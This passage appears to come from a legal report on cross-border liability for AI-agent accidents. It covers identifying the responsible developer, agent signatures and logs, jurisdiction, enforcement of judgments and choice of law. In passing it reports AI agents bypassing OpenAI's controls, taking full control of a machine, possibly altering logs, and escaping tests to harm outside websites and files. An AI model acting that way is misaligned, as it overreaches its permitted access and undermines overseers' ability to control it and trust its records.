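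Governments withhold such evidence because publishing it would show the other side how they got it. Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said in May 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish it. The announcements were meant to isolate and warn Russia, which only required allies to trust one another. A shipping company suing for its losses would need evidence that a judge could examine. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The indictment gave much more detail, but the officers have not stood trial, so no court has tested it.

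A government could help the victim of an AI accident in the same way, by asking its cyber security agency to compare logs from several victims. That would be easier than tracing a hostile military, because agents that are trying to finish a test do not usually try hard to hide which company runs them. An agency that relied on intercepted messages might still refuse to let a court use them, and the victim would then have only the agency's press release as evidence.

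### How much proof a court wants

In an ordinary civil claim, English and American courts treat a fact as proven if it is more likely than not. A judge who thinks it 60% likely that the agents were OpenAI's will therefore award full damages if the rest of the claim succeeds. German and Austrian courts require more certainty. In 1970, in the case of a woman who claimed to be the tsar's daughter Anastasia, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a judge must be certain enough to silence doubt, but need not exclude it altogether. Austrian courts ordinarily look for a high probability. The clues on the wiki would probably have satisfied an English judge without OpenAI's confirmation, but an Austrian judge might have hesitated.

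The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has no single standard of proof. In the Corfu Channel case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and 44 men died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. The court held in 1949 that a victim state often cannot obtain direct proof because another state controls the territory where the evidence lies. The victim state may therefore have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had watched the channel closely, and the court's experts found that its lookouts would have seen anybody laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

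Proof was still difficult, because the court accepted indirect evidence only if it left "no room for reasonable doubt". That is closer to the standard in a criminal trial than to the English civil standard.

In 2007, when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the court demanded evidence that was "fully conclusive" because the charge was exceptionally grave. It applied the same standard in deciding whether the killers' acts counted as Serbia's own. For the lesser charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Bosnia also asked to see the passages Serbia had blacked out in its defence council's records, but the court declined to order Serbia to produce them.

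The evidence in a case between Iran and the United States, decided in 2003, is closer to the technical evidence in AI accidents. The US tried to justify an attack on Iranian oil platforms by saying that Iran had laid the mine that damaged a US warship. It pointed out that other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching known Iranian ones. The court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

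A state that accused the US of failing to supervise an AI company would probably face a lower standard of proof than Bosnia did, because the accusation is much less serious than genocide. The reasoning in Corfu Channel would help the complaining state, since the logs are in American territory. The US could reply that the logs belong to a private company and that it has never seen them.

None of these courts would necessarily need to know why the model acted as it did. Marques, a researcher in law and cyber security at Leeds Beckett University, argues that the opacity of AI shifts the focus of international law from what people intended to what happened and whether it was foreseeable. That spares claimants the hopeless task of finding an intention, but Marques still requires a link between the state's conduct and the harm, and establishing that link starts with identifying the right system.

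### Identifiers, logs and independent access

One proposed remedy is to give agents identifiers, roughly like number plates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) sets out a version. In the form now in use, the developer publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a prankster could not pose as OpenAI, which has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests this way since 2025.

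Signatures would work best for agents that customers use every day, such as one that cancels the pharmacy's orders. They might also have helped with the wiki. Willison infers that the agents' web traffic passed through an OpenAI proxy, a computer that forwards requests, and the proxy could have signed them. But wiki software that old would not have checked signatures, and the moderator would have needed to know where to look for them. Signatures would have done little for Hugging Face, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls and some of their requests came from other companies' machines.

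Logs need to be kept because victims find out late. Anthropic could examine its April tests in July only because it had kept the transcripts. The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to be kept for at least six months. That would have covered every delay in the table, but it is short for a lawsuit, and the rule was not written for developers' internal tests. An agent that gains full control of a machine, as OpenAI's did, could also alter the logs on it, so a second copy has to be kept somewhere the agent cannot reach.

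Independent access would answer the suspicion that a company chooses what to reveal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an early example. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and focused on 7 to 13 July. They made clear that they did not examine earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact the report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

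This was a real check on OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved, but it was not designed to find other victims or measure anyone's loss. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they want to stay on good terms with the company. Investigators with legal powers, like those who examine plane crashes, would not depend on a company's goodwill in their own country. But an Austrian investigator would have no right to enter an office in San Francisco, and no investigator would look for an accident that nobody had reported.

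All three remedies rely on a developer that runs its own model. If somebody downloads Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 and runs it on a rented server, the developer has no log of what it did, and the user can remove any identifier and delete the local records. Experts may recognise the model from its writing style or behaviour, but that identifies the developer, not the person using it. The best remaining evidence is the cloud company's record of who rented the server. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would make such records more reliable. The rule would not cover a person running the model on a home computer.

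## Which courts can hear the claim, and will other countries honour the judgment?

Once the victim of an AI accident knows which company ran the system, they must find a court with jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case. A court in the victim's own country is usually the most convenient, but it can only seize property in that country. If the company has none there, the victim must ask courts elsewhere to enforce the judgment, and they may refuse because they think the first court should not have heard the case. The victim therefore needs to consider where the company keeps its assets before deciding where to sue.

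### Suing a company based in the EU

In the 1970s a potash mining company based in Mulhouse, in eastern France, discharged salt into the Rhine. A Dutch nursery downstream, which irrigated mostly with river water, said the salt damaged its plants and forced it to take expensive countermeasures. It sued in Rotterdam, but the court there decided that only a French court could hear the claim.

European rules let a claimant sue in the defendant's home country. For a tort, a wrong other than a breach of contract, the claimant may also sue at "the place where the harmful event occurred". In *Bier v Mines de Potasse* (1976), a case about salt discharged into a river, the European Court of Justice had to decide whether that meant the place of the discharge or the place of the damage. It let the claimant choose either. The court reasoned that counting only the place of the discharge would often lead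 back to the defendant's home court, which claimants could already use, while counting only the place of the damage would sometimes deny them a court close to the cause.

Suppose the software firm whose agent cancelled the Lisbon pharmacy's 300 orders has its office and servers in Lyon. Under the *Bier* rule, which is now part of an EU regulation, the pharmacy can sue in France or in Portugal. A Spanish investor who owns the pharmacy cannot sue in Madrid over lost dividends. In 1990 the court turned away two French companies that had lost money only through their German subsidiaries, after banks cancelled the loans for a building project and the work stopped. In a passage reproduced on the legal database InterLex, the judges contrasted this indirect loss with the Rhine case, where the salt itself had travelled to the nursery.

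Damage is harder to locate when an agent deletes files. The Kenyan clinic in the earlier example kept its records in Germany, so a German court could probably hear a claim against a Dutch firm that wiped them. But cloud companies often copy files between data centres in several countries, and a customer may not know which copy the agent deleted first.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on where people can sue for harm to their reputation online in *eDate Advertising and MGN* (2011), and its rule does not depend on where the servers are. A man in Germany had objected that an Austrian website used his full name in a report about his criminal conviction, and the French actor Olivier Martinez had objected to a British newspaper's online story about him and the singer Kylie Minogue. The court held that such a person can claim for all the harm either where the publisher is established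 or at their own "centre of interests", generally where they live. They can also sue in any other member state where people could read the page, but only for the harm in that state.

In *Bolagsupplysningen and Ilsjan* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company's centre of interests is where it does most of its business. An Estonian company that did most of its business in Sweden had sued in Estonia after a Swedish trade association put it on an online blacklist for alleged fraud. The court held that such a company could sue for its entire loss in Sweden. It also held that a claimant can't seek a correction or removal in the courts of every country where a page is visible, because either one changes the page for everyone.

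These rulings would help a Slovenian accountant if a French company's chatbot told people that she stole from her clients. She could probably sue in Slovenia for her whole loss. The company might object that a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so there is no single text to remove. This seems a weak argument against jurisdiction, since her reputation would still suffer most where she lives and works. It is a stronger argument against ordering a correction, because the company may be unable to guarantee what its model will write next.

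It can also be hard to say where a financial loss occurred. Harald Kolassa, an investor in Vienna, used other banks to buy certificates issued by Barclays, a London bank, and lost money on them. The University of Aberdeen's *Harald Kolassa v Barclays Bank plc*, a summary of the 2015 judgment, reports that he could sue at home because the loss occurred there, particularly if it fell directly on an Austrian bank account. IPPT's *Universal Music* (2016) excerpts a case in which a Dutch company wanted to sue Czech lawyers in the Netherlands over a mistake in a contract. The court was more cautious this time, holding that a loss in a bank account is not enough without other links to the country, since a company with several accounts could have paid from any of them.

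The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Volkswagen AG* (2020) is closer to a claim over a faulty AI product. Volkswagen had fitted cars in Germany with software that cheated in emissions tests, and 574 people who bought these cars in Austria passed their claims to a consumer association. The cars were defective once Volkswagen installed the software, but the court held that the damage occurred in Austria, when the buyers paid more than the cars were worth. It added that manufacturers who unlawfully tamper with cars sold in other member states can expect to face claims there.

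By the same reasoning, a Belgian hospital that bought a scanner with a faulty AI system from a Belgian dealer could sue the German manufacturer in Belgium, even before the scanner had misdiagnosed anybody. A manufacturer that had made an honest mistake would argue that the ruling does not apply to it, because Volkswagen had cheated on purpose. The hospital could instead sue where the scanner was made, which the court treated as the place of the cause in a 2014 ruling on defective products, quoted by EU Law Radar. An AI model may have no single place of manufacture, because engineers in one country often train it on computers in several others.

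### When the company is outside the EU

The choice that *Bier* gives claimants applies only against defendants based in the EU. Against an American or Chinese developer, the regulation mostly leaves each member state to apply its own rules, which differ.

German judges treat a tort as happening both where somebody acted and where the damage occurred, so a victim in Germany has much the same choice as the Dutch nursery. German law also lets a claimant sue a foreign company wherever it has property in Germany, if the dispute has some real connection with the country.

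Austrian law would be less helpful to the host of DseWiki. Its special rule for damage claims covers injured people and damaged physical objects, and allows a suit only in the place where the harmful conduct happened. A claimant can also sue where a foreign company has assets in Austria, unless those assets are worth far less than the claim. Failing that, Austria's Supreme Court can assign the case to an Austrian court if suing abroad would be impossible or unreasonable, though OpenAI would reply that Californian courts are open to anybody.

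A consumer with a contract is better off, because EU law lets consumers sue at home, even when the seller is outside the EU, if the seller directs its business at their country. A Spaniard whose AI assistant booked the wrong hotel could sue its American provider in Spain. A gym whose waiting list the same assistant disrupted could not use this rule, because it never bought anything from the provider.

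Claimants can also sue the Irish subsidiaries of large American developers under the ordinary EU rules. But a subsidiary is a separate company, and it will point out that it only deals with European customers and that its parent trained and tested the model.

### Suing a developer at home in the United States

American courts can hear any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office. OpenAI and Anthropic have their main offices in California, so a foreign victim can sue them there without showing that the accident was connected to the state. Both companies also have assets there, so a claimant who wins does not need another country's courts to enforce the judgment. American courts also order defendants to hand over far more documents than most European courts do, which matters when the developer has nearly all the evidence.

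An American lawsuit may still cost more than the loss, except in a small claims court. California's small claims courts hear claims by individuals for up to $12,500 and do not let lawyers represent either side at the hearing. A claim for the roughly €4,500 of working time on the wiki would be under that limit. The claimant would still need a legal ground for payment, and OpenAI could appeal.

A more serious obstacle for large claims is forum non conveniens, a doctrine that allows a judge with jurisdiction to decline a case because another court is better placed to hear it. The doctrine determined where victims of the 1984 Bhopal gas leak could seek compensation from Union Carbide. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986), 145 lawsuits on behalf of about 200,000 people had reached that court. India's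 government, which had given itself the exclusive right to represent the victims, also sued there. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Union Carbide ponders Bhopal-suit ruling*, it argued that its own courts were too crowded and could not handle such a large case.

In May 1986 Judge John Keenan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the Bhopal lawsuits. He was "firmly convinced" that the Indian courts were much better placed to establish the cause and decide who was liable. An appeal court agreed in January 1987. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987) summarises the appeal court's reasons: nearly all the main witnesses and documents were in India, Union Carbide had accepted the jurisdiction of the Indian courts, and by then India's government wanted to proceed there itself.

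The appeal court kept only one of the three conditions Keenan had attached to the dismissal. Union Carbide had to accept Indian jurisdiction and could not argue that the claims were too late. The court removed the requirement that the company disclose evidence under the broader American rules, because the Indian side would have been bound only by the narrower Indian ones. It also removed the requirement to honour an Indian judgment in the United States, because New York law would generally make such a judgment binding anyway.

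India's Supreme Court later approved a settlement of $470 million, according to Quimbee's *Bi v. Union Carbide Chemicals & Plastics Co*. People had registered more than 487,000 claims in India by the time of Keenan's ruling, so an equal division would have given less than $1,000 per claim. Krishnan's *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (2020) presents the case as one in which Indian victims failed to get justice in the United States. Nobody knows whether American juries would have awarded more, but Union Carbide clearly preferred to defend the claims in India.

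A developer whose own test went wrong would find it harder to repeat Union Carbide's argument. Its logs, its test instructions and the staff who handled the alarms are mostly in its American offices, and the victim abroad can describe little beyond the damage. The argument is stronger when a foreign deployer gave the agent its task. If the Kenyan clinic sued the developer in California, a judge might well tell it to sue in Singapore instead, where the bookkeeping firm has its records and staff.

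California courts can suspend a case even when there is evidence in the state. In *Stangvik v Shiley* (1991), California's Supreme Court upheld the suspension of lawsuits by Norwegian and Swedish families over heart valves that a Californian company had designed and made. The families had to try the courts in their own countries first.

### Suing a foreign developer in the United States

When a company from another state or country harms somebody in California, the claimant must show, to sue there, that the company had enough contact with California and that the claim is connected with that contact. The Supreme Court applied this test to defective products in *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court*, which SCOTUSblog summarises. Ford cars had crashed in Montana and Minnesota, and Ford argued that the victims could not sue there because it had designed, built and first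 sold those cars elsewhere. In March 2021 all eight justices who took part ruled against Ford. The court held that advertising, selling and servicing cars in both states was enough.

An AI company can do business in a state without having premises there. *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerned a Californian who bought sportswear on his phone. He alleged that Shopify, a Canadian company that handles payments for online shops, had secretly placed tracking files on the phone and used the data to build a profile of him to sell. Shopify argued that it operates everywhere and had not singled out California, where only 8% of its merchants were. It accepted that people could sue it in New York, Delaware or Canada.

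Ten of the 11 judges decided that the Californian could sue in California. The majority stressed that Shopify knew from location data that the phone was there. It overruled earlier decisions that had required a company to pay special attention to a state before it could be sued there, because a company that targeted all 50 states equally could then escape nearly all their courts. It also compared the tracking files to a stranger who enters a Californian's home by deception and takes information from private papers.

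*Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, strongly criticised the Ninth Circuit's Shopify decision but welcomed the judges' refusal to invent special rules for the internet. Shopify had warned that the ruling could expose it to lawsuits in all 50 states, and the majority saw nothing unfair in that if the company behaved the same way in each state. The decision binds only federal courts in the western United States. The US Supreme Court said in 2014 that it was leaving questions about virtual contacts "for another day".

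The Ninth Circuit's reasoning fits a company that sells an AI service to Californians and records where they are. It fits less well when an agent goes somewhere unintended during a test. If a Chinese developer's agent damaged a website in Oregon, the developer could say that nobody had chosen Oregon or known where the website was. The victim could answer that the developer had chosen to give the agent access to the internet, where it would eventually reach American websites. The Ninth Circuit has usually required more than foreseeable harm, which favours the developer.

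Downloadable models raise another difficulty, because an earlier Ninth Circuit decision required an online seller to have some control over where its products ended up, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to copy has almost none. It would be easier to sue over a paid service that the same developer offers to American customers.

### When a government ran the system

The defendant may be a state. The UK AI Security Institute, whose hacking tests in July led AI agents to act against real people and organisations, is part of the British government. Courts in one state ordinarily refuse to hear claims against another state, under the rule of state immunity.

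Most countries make an exception to state immunity for commercial activity. If a state-owned airline's AI booking agent charges passengers twice, they can usually sue the airline as they would a private one. The exception would rarely cover testing models for public safety, running a tax office or policing, because private businesses do not exercise these powers.

Many countries also allow claims against a foreign state for torts on their own territory. This exception fits software badly because legislators had in mind accidents such as an embassy driver running somebody over. A 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which is not in force but which judges consult, limits the exception to death, physical injury and damage to tangible property. Some of the conduct must have taken place in the country where the victim sues, and the person responsible must have been there at the time. If government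 staff in London ran an agent that wiped a company's files in Oregon, the claim would not meet the convention's conditions, because the staff were not in Oregon and the agent damaged nothing tangible.

American law does not limit the exception to tangible property, but courts have read it as requiring the whole tort to take place in the United States. In 2017 a federal appeal court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because the people who planned and ran the operation were abroad. An English judge read the British exception more broadly in 2022, when Saudi Arabia claimed immunity against a dissident in London who said that it had put spyware on his phones. The judge held that it was enough for some of the acts to have taken place in Britain. The dissident was claiming for personal injury, including psychiatric harm. A British company that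 had lost only data could not have relied on the exception, which covers only injury to people and damage to tangible property.

Victims can sometimes get around state immunity by choosing a different court or defendant. A foreign company could sue the British government in England, since a government cannot claim this immunity in its own courts, or sue a private contractor that helped to run the tests. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit refused to grant state immunity to NSO, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Even when an exception to immunity allows a suit against a foreign state, the judgment is hard to collect, because a separate immunity protects most state property from seizure.

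### The Hague Judgments Convention

A court judgment has no automatic force in another country. The most ambitious worldwide attempt to change this is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019). It was drafted by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an organisation of states that writes common rules for cross-border cases. Courts in the participating countries must enforce each other's judgments without reopening the merits if the case has one of the links listed in article 5. They can still refuse for a few reasons, such as fraud or a failure to notify the defendant properly. They can also refuse to enforce any part of an award that exceeds the actual loss, such as American-style punitive damages.

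The convention took effect in September 2023 between Ukraine and the EU, except Denmark. It has since taken effect for Uruguay and the United Kingdom, and in 2026 for Albania, Montenegro and Andorra, as HCCH (2026) announced. That makes 33 parties, counting the EU itself. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are not parties. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified, according to the status table in HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2025). China has not signed.

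For accidents, the important link is in article 5(1)(j), which covers claims outside contract for death, physical injury, or damage to or loss of tangible property. The act or omission that directly caused the harm must have happened in the country whose court gave the judgment, regardless of where the victim suffered the harm.

Article 5(1)(j) covers only one of the two places where *Bier* lets a claimant sue. The Dutch nursery could sue where the salt damaged its plants, but only a French judgment would have qualified for enforcement abroad under the article. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian in Hamburg, a German judgment may qualify, provided judges regard the robot's movements as the act that caused the injury. A British operator would argue that the real mistake happened in its control room in Leeds.

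### A German judgment on lost data

Suppose an agent escapes from a Californian developer's test and deletes the client files of a tax consultancy in Cologne. A German court accepts the case because the damage happened in Germany, and awards €200,000. The developer has no property there and refuses to pay.

The Hague convention does not help, because the United States is not a party, and it would not help much even if the United States ratified it. Its rule on property damage covers only tangible property, and the act that caused the damage must have taken place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The files are probably not tangible property, since the agent left the disks in working order, and the act took place in California, or wherever the agent was running, not in Germany. The consultancy would need one of the other links in article 5. It would have one if the developer had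 argued its defence in Cologne without contesting the court's jurisdiction, or if the claim arose from the work of a German branch that was not a separate company. Clients of the consultancy who sued over the exposure of their tax details could not use the convention at all, because it excludes privacy cases.

The consultancy must therefore rely on the law of the state where it wants to collect. Most American states have adopted one of two model statutes on foreign judgments. California has the newer one, which covers judgments for money but not fines or taxes. A Californian judge would not retry the case and would have to enforce the German judgment unless the developer proved a ground for refusal. German courts are impartial and the developer knew about the lawsuit, so the developer's best argument would be that the German court had no jurisdiction over it.

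The judge would decide this by American standards. Under German law, it is enough that the damage happened in Germany, but an American judge will ask what the developer itself had to do with the country. If a German customer had been using the agent, the consultancy could rely on the Ford decision, since the developer sells its service in Germany and the service caused harm there. An agent that escaped from a test has no such connection to the developer's German sales.

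The developer would then cite *Walden v Fiore* (2014). An officer at Atlanta's airport had seized cash from two travellers who lived in Nevada, and the Supreme Court held that they could not sue him in Nevada because they were his only link with the state. The consultancy could reply that the officer never did anything in Nevada, while the agent acted on a computer in Germany. The Ninth Circuit's comparison with a stranger entering a home supports that reply, but Shopify knew where the phone was, whereas the developer may not have known where the files were. The outcome is hard to predict, and the consultancy would have to pay American lawyers to argue the point.

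A developer that persuades an American judge to send a case abroad usually has to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction, as Union Carbide did. It then loses its best argument against the eventual judgment, but can still raise others, such as fraud. The oil company Texaco, which Chevron later bought, had a pollution case moved from New York to Ecuador on these terms. Ecuadorian courts ordered Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion, but in 2014 a New York judge found that the claimants' lawyer had won by bribery and fraud, and barred enforcement in the United States.

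Judgments over a chatbot's false statements are a special case. A 2010 federal statute bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or the claimant would also have won in the United States. If an American company had built the chatbot that defamed the Slovenian accountant, a California court might refuse to enforce her Slovenian judgment.

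British developers are also well protected against a foreign judgment over lost data. The United Kingdom has joined the Hague convention, but article 5(1)(j) does not cover such losses. Under the older English rules, which still apply alongside it, judges honour a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or agreed to its courts' jurisdiction. In 1990 the Court of Appeal applied these rules and refused to enforce a judgment that asbestos victims had won in Texas against Cape, an English mining company.

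The Cologne consultancy's best option may be to enforce its judgment in Ireland. EU countries enforce each other's judgments even when the defendant is American and the first court relied on its own national rules to hear the case. The consultancy could ask an Irish court to seize the developer's shares in its Irish subsidiary, or money that the subsidiary owes the developer. A developer with a large European business would probably pay €200,000 to avoid that, but one with no assets in Europe could ignore the judgment until someone tried to enforce it in California.

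## Which country's law decides the claim?

A court that agrees to hear a claim must still decide which country's law to use, and that choice can settle the outcome. In 1892 Alabama's highest court heard the case of an Alabama railway worker injured when a link between two freight cars broke in Mississippi. Railway employees had missed the fault before the train left Alabama. Under Alabama law the railway had to pay, but under Mississippi law an employer was not liable when one worker's carelessness injured another. The court applied Mississippi law because the injury happened there, and the man lost the money a jury had awarded him.

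An AI accident can involve more countries than other cross-border accidents do. National laws differ on whether a victim must prove negligence, whether deleted files count as damaged property and the deadline for suing. Each court uses its own country's rules to decide which law applies, so the result can depend on where the victim sues.

### The EU's Rome II Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, gives every member state except Denmark the same rules for choosing which law governs non-contractual claims. Courts in Lisbon and Warsaw should therefore pick the same law, which removes one reason to prefer one court over another. The chosen law can be that of a non-EU country. It governs who is liable, how much they owe, who has to prove what and when the claim expires, but the court still follows its own procedure.

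Rome II does not cover claims over privacy, defamation, nuclear damage or a state's use of public authority. If a chatbot falsely called a Slovenian accountant a thief, Slovenia's own rules would therefore determine which country's law applies to the accountant's claim.

The court first checks whether the two sides have agreed on a law. Any parties can do this after the accident, but only businesses can do it beforehand, and only through a freely negotiated agreement that does not affect anyone else's rights. A developer's contract with a hospital therefore cannot determine which law applies to claims by the hospital's patients.

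Unless the parties have agreed on which law applies, article 4 generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where the indirect consequences were felt. If the victim and the defendant live in the same country, that country's law applies instead, so two Belgian residents who collide on an Austrian ski slope use Belgian law. EU lawmakers thought the place of damage struck a "fair balance" because victims get the law of the place where they or their property were, and a company that sends something abroad can expect that country's law to apply.

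Article 4 also has an escape clause, which lets a court use another country's law if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with that country, for instance through a contract. If an architect in Vienna hires a Dutch company's AI agent under a contract governed by Dutch law and the agent ruins her drawings, a judge might apply Dutch law to her negligence claim too.

Whichever law applies, the judge can take account of the safety rules in force where the defendant acted. In a road accident, these would include the local speed limit. A Californian developer could point to its compliance with American testing rules as evidence of care, but this would not be a complete defence.

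Article 5 has a separate rule for products. Park, in *International Products Liability Litigation*, imagines an Englishman who buys Swiss chocolate in Italy, eats it in Paris, falls ill on returning to London and misses a profitable deal in New York. Under article 5, English law would apply if the chocolate was on sale in England, where he lives. Otherwise the law of Italy, where he bought it, would apply if it was on sale there, and failing that, the law of the country where the damage occurred, if it was on sale there. New York is irrelevant because the lost deal is an indirect consequence. If the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen sales of such chocolate in the country whose law would apply, the law of the manufacturer's own country applies instead. The common-residence rule and the escape clause also apply to products.

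For environmental damage, article 7 lets the victim choose between the law of the place where the damage occurred and the law of the place where the event that caused it happened. The Dutch nursery that sued over salt in the Rhine could now choose Dutch or French law. EU lawmakers favoured the victim on the principle that the polluter pays. The Commission also warned in 2003 that, without this choice, a factory owner might build next to a border, discharge waste into a river and benefit from a neighbour's laxer law.

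### American, Hague and Chinese rules

The United States has no national rule for deciding which law applies, and each state has its own. About ten states still use the law of the place of injury, as Alabama did in 1892. This makes the choice of law easy to predict, but where the injury happens can be a matter of chance.

Roughly half the states instead apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centred. In personal injury cases they start with the law of the place of injury and depart from it if another state has a stronger link. Washington's Supreme Court did so in a 1976 case about a scaffold made in Washington that killed a man in Kansas. The court applied Washington law, which had no limit on compensation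 for a death, instead of Kansas law, which limited it to $50,000.

American judges can also apply different laws to different questions in one case, such as one state's law to fault and another's to the amount of damages. Under Rome II, a single law normally covers both.

Under HCCH's *Convention of 2 October 1973 on the Law Applicable to Products Liability*, the law of the victim's home country applies if the company has its main place of business there or the victim acquired the product there. Otherwise, the law of the country where the injury happened applies if the victim lives there, the company has its main place of business there or the victim acquired the product there. If neither test is met, the victim can choose between the law of the company's country and that of the place of injury. A company can exclude the law of the victim's home country or the place of injury by proving that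 it could not have foreseen its products being sold there.

HCCH lists 11 parties to the convention, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, but not Ireland, the United States, China, Kenya or Brazil. Courts in the EU countries that joined apply it instead of Rome II to product claims. It is unclear whether they should apply it to AI, because its definition of a product does not mention software. Henckel (2023), in *Issues of conflicting laws*, thinks including AI would suit the convention's purpose, since the official commentary refers to all products made or altered by human hand.

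Under China's 2010 statute on choice of law, the law of the victim's home applies to claims over defective products, but the victim can instead choose the law of the company's main place of business or of the place where the damage occurred. For other torts, Chinese courts apply the law of the place of the tort, unless both sides live in the same country or agree on a law afterwards. The statute does not define the place of the tort, which could be where the defendant acted or where the damage occurred.

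### One dosing error in three countries

Suppose a Californian developer makes an AI tool that calculates doses of a blood thinner, and the developer's Irish subsidiary licenses the tool to hospitals abroad. After a faulty update, patients in Paris, Nairobi and São Paulo receive too much of the drug and suffer internal bleeding. None of them has a contract with either company.

A French court would apply French law to the Paris patient's claim under the Hague convention, because the patient was injured in France and lives there. If the judge decided that the convention does not cover software, Rome II would still lead to French law, because French hospitals buy the tool.

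A Kenyan court would probably apply Kenyan law, even if the companies argued that any mistake happened in California. The Privy Council in London rejected a similar argument in 1971, in a case against an English company that had supplied a drug containing thalidomide to Australia. It held that the wrong was the company's failure to warn the mother in New South Wales, where she took the drug. That decision was about jurisdiction and does not bind Kenyan judges, but Kenya's courts follow the English common-law tradition, and the reasoning fits a tool that gave a Nairobi hospital no warning of a wrong dose.

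A Brazilian court would probably apply Brazilian law. Under a 1942 statute, an obligation is governed by the law of the country where it arose, and for an injury in a São Paulo hospital that is most naturally Brazil. Brazil also treats its consumer protection rules as a matter of public policy, so a judge would be reluctant to apply foreign rules instead.

All three patients could instead sue the subsidiary in Ireland. The Irish judge would have to apply French, Kenyan and Brazilian law to the same software fault, probably with translations and expert evidence on each. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) notes this difficulty in group claims, where courts must decide separately where each victim's damage occurred. Some member states suggested splitting such claims into batches, one for each law.

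Suing an Irish company in Ireland would not by itself make Irish law apply to the Kenyan patient's claim. If Kenyan law offered less, the patient could try the escape clause, but the licence from the Irish subsidiary is a weak connection to Ireland when the patient, the hospital and the injury are all in Nairobi.

California's rules give the least certain answer. Its courts use their own law unless one side asks for another and shows that it differs. The judge then asks what interest each state or country has in seeing its law applied, and whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied. In 1974 California's Supreme Court refused to apply a Mexican limit on compensation after a Mexican man died in a car crash in California. It reasoned that the limit was meant to protect defendants who lived in Mexico, and no defendant in the case did. The Kenyan patient would argue that Kenya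 likewise has no reason to protect a Californian developer.

The developer would cite a 2010 decision against a man who was exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma and later moved to California. The court applied an Oklahoma time limit that ended his claim, even though the company he sued was from neither state, because Oklahoma had an interest in how its law treated businesses operating there. Kenya might similarly want to attract suppliers of medical software. The developer's argument is stronger because the Kenyan patient was hurt in Kenya, whereas the Mexican man died in California.

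If a French tourist received the wrong dose in the Nairobi hospital, no country would have the pair of links that the Hague convention requires, because she lives in France, was injured in Kenya and never acquired the tool. She would then choose between Kenyan law and the law of the defendant's country. Under Rome II, French law would apply because the tool is also sold in France.

| Patient | Court in the patient's own country | Irish court | Californian court, if a party asks for foreign law |
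|---|---|---|---|
| Paris patient | French law | French law | French or Californian law |
| Nairobi patient | Probably Kenyan law | Kenyan law | Kenyan law more likely than Californian |
| São Paulo patient | Probably Brazilian law | Brazilian law | Brazilian or Californian law |
| French tourist in Nairobi | Kenyan law or that of the defendant's country; French law if the convention does not cover software | French law | Unclear |

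The Irish answers assume that the companies marketed the tool in the patient's country. This is clear when a hospital buys a licence, but less clear when a nurse downloads a free version. Fossati, in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, notes that scholars read "marketed" broadly, so software that anyone can download may count as marketed everywhere. Its developer could then hardly claim that it did not expect a user in Nairobi. Henckel points out that a developer can avoid this by restricting the system to certain languages or locations. If the company had blocked Kenyan users and the nurse had got around the block, it would have a good argument that the law of its own country applies.

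### An agent that nobody bought

It is harder to decide which country's law applies if a Californian developer's agent escapes and deletes a Cologne tax consultancy's client files from rented servers in Iceland, and the developer was only testing the agent and had never sold it.

Article 5 does not work here, because each of its steps requires a country where somebody marketed the product. A German court would probably treat the claim as one about a carelessly run test and turn to article 4, which applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. The developer could argue that the damage occurred in Iceland, where the agent changed the contents of the disks, and that the disruption in Cologne was an indirect consequence. The consultancy could reply that the disks still work and that it lost the use of its files, which it needed in Cologne.

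Neither side can cite a ruling directly on the point. For property with no fixed location, such as cryptocurrency recorded on computers around the world, Henckel suggests treating the damage as occurring where the victim lives or has its centre of interests. The consultancy's files did have a location, but the consultancy may not have known or cared which country they were in, and the cloud company could have moved them the next day. In a 2012 trademark case, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to treat a server's location as the place where the infringement was committed, because that location was too uncertain. That case concerned where the defendant acted, but the objection applies equally to where the damage occurred.

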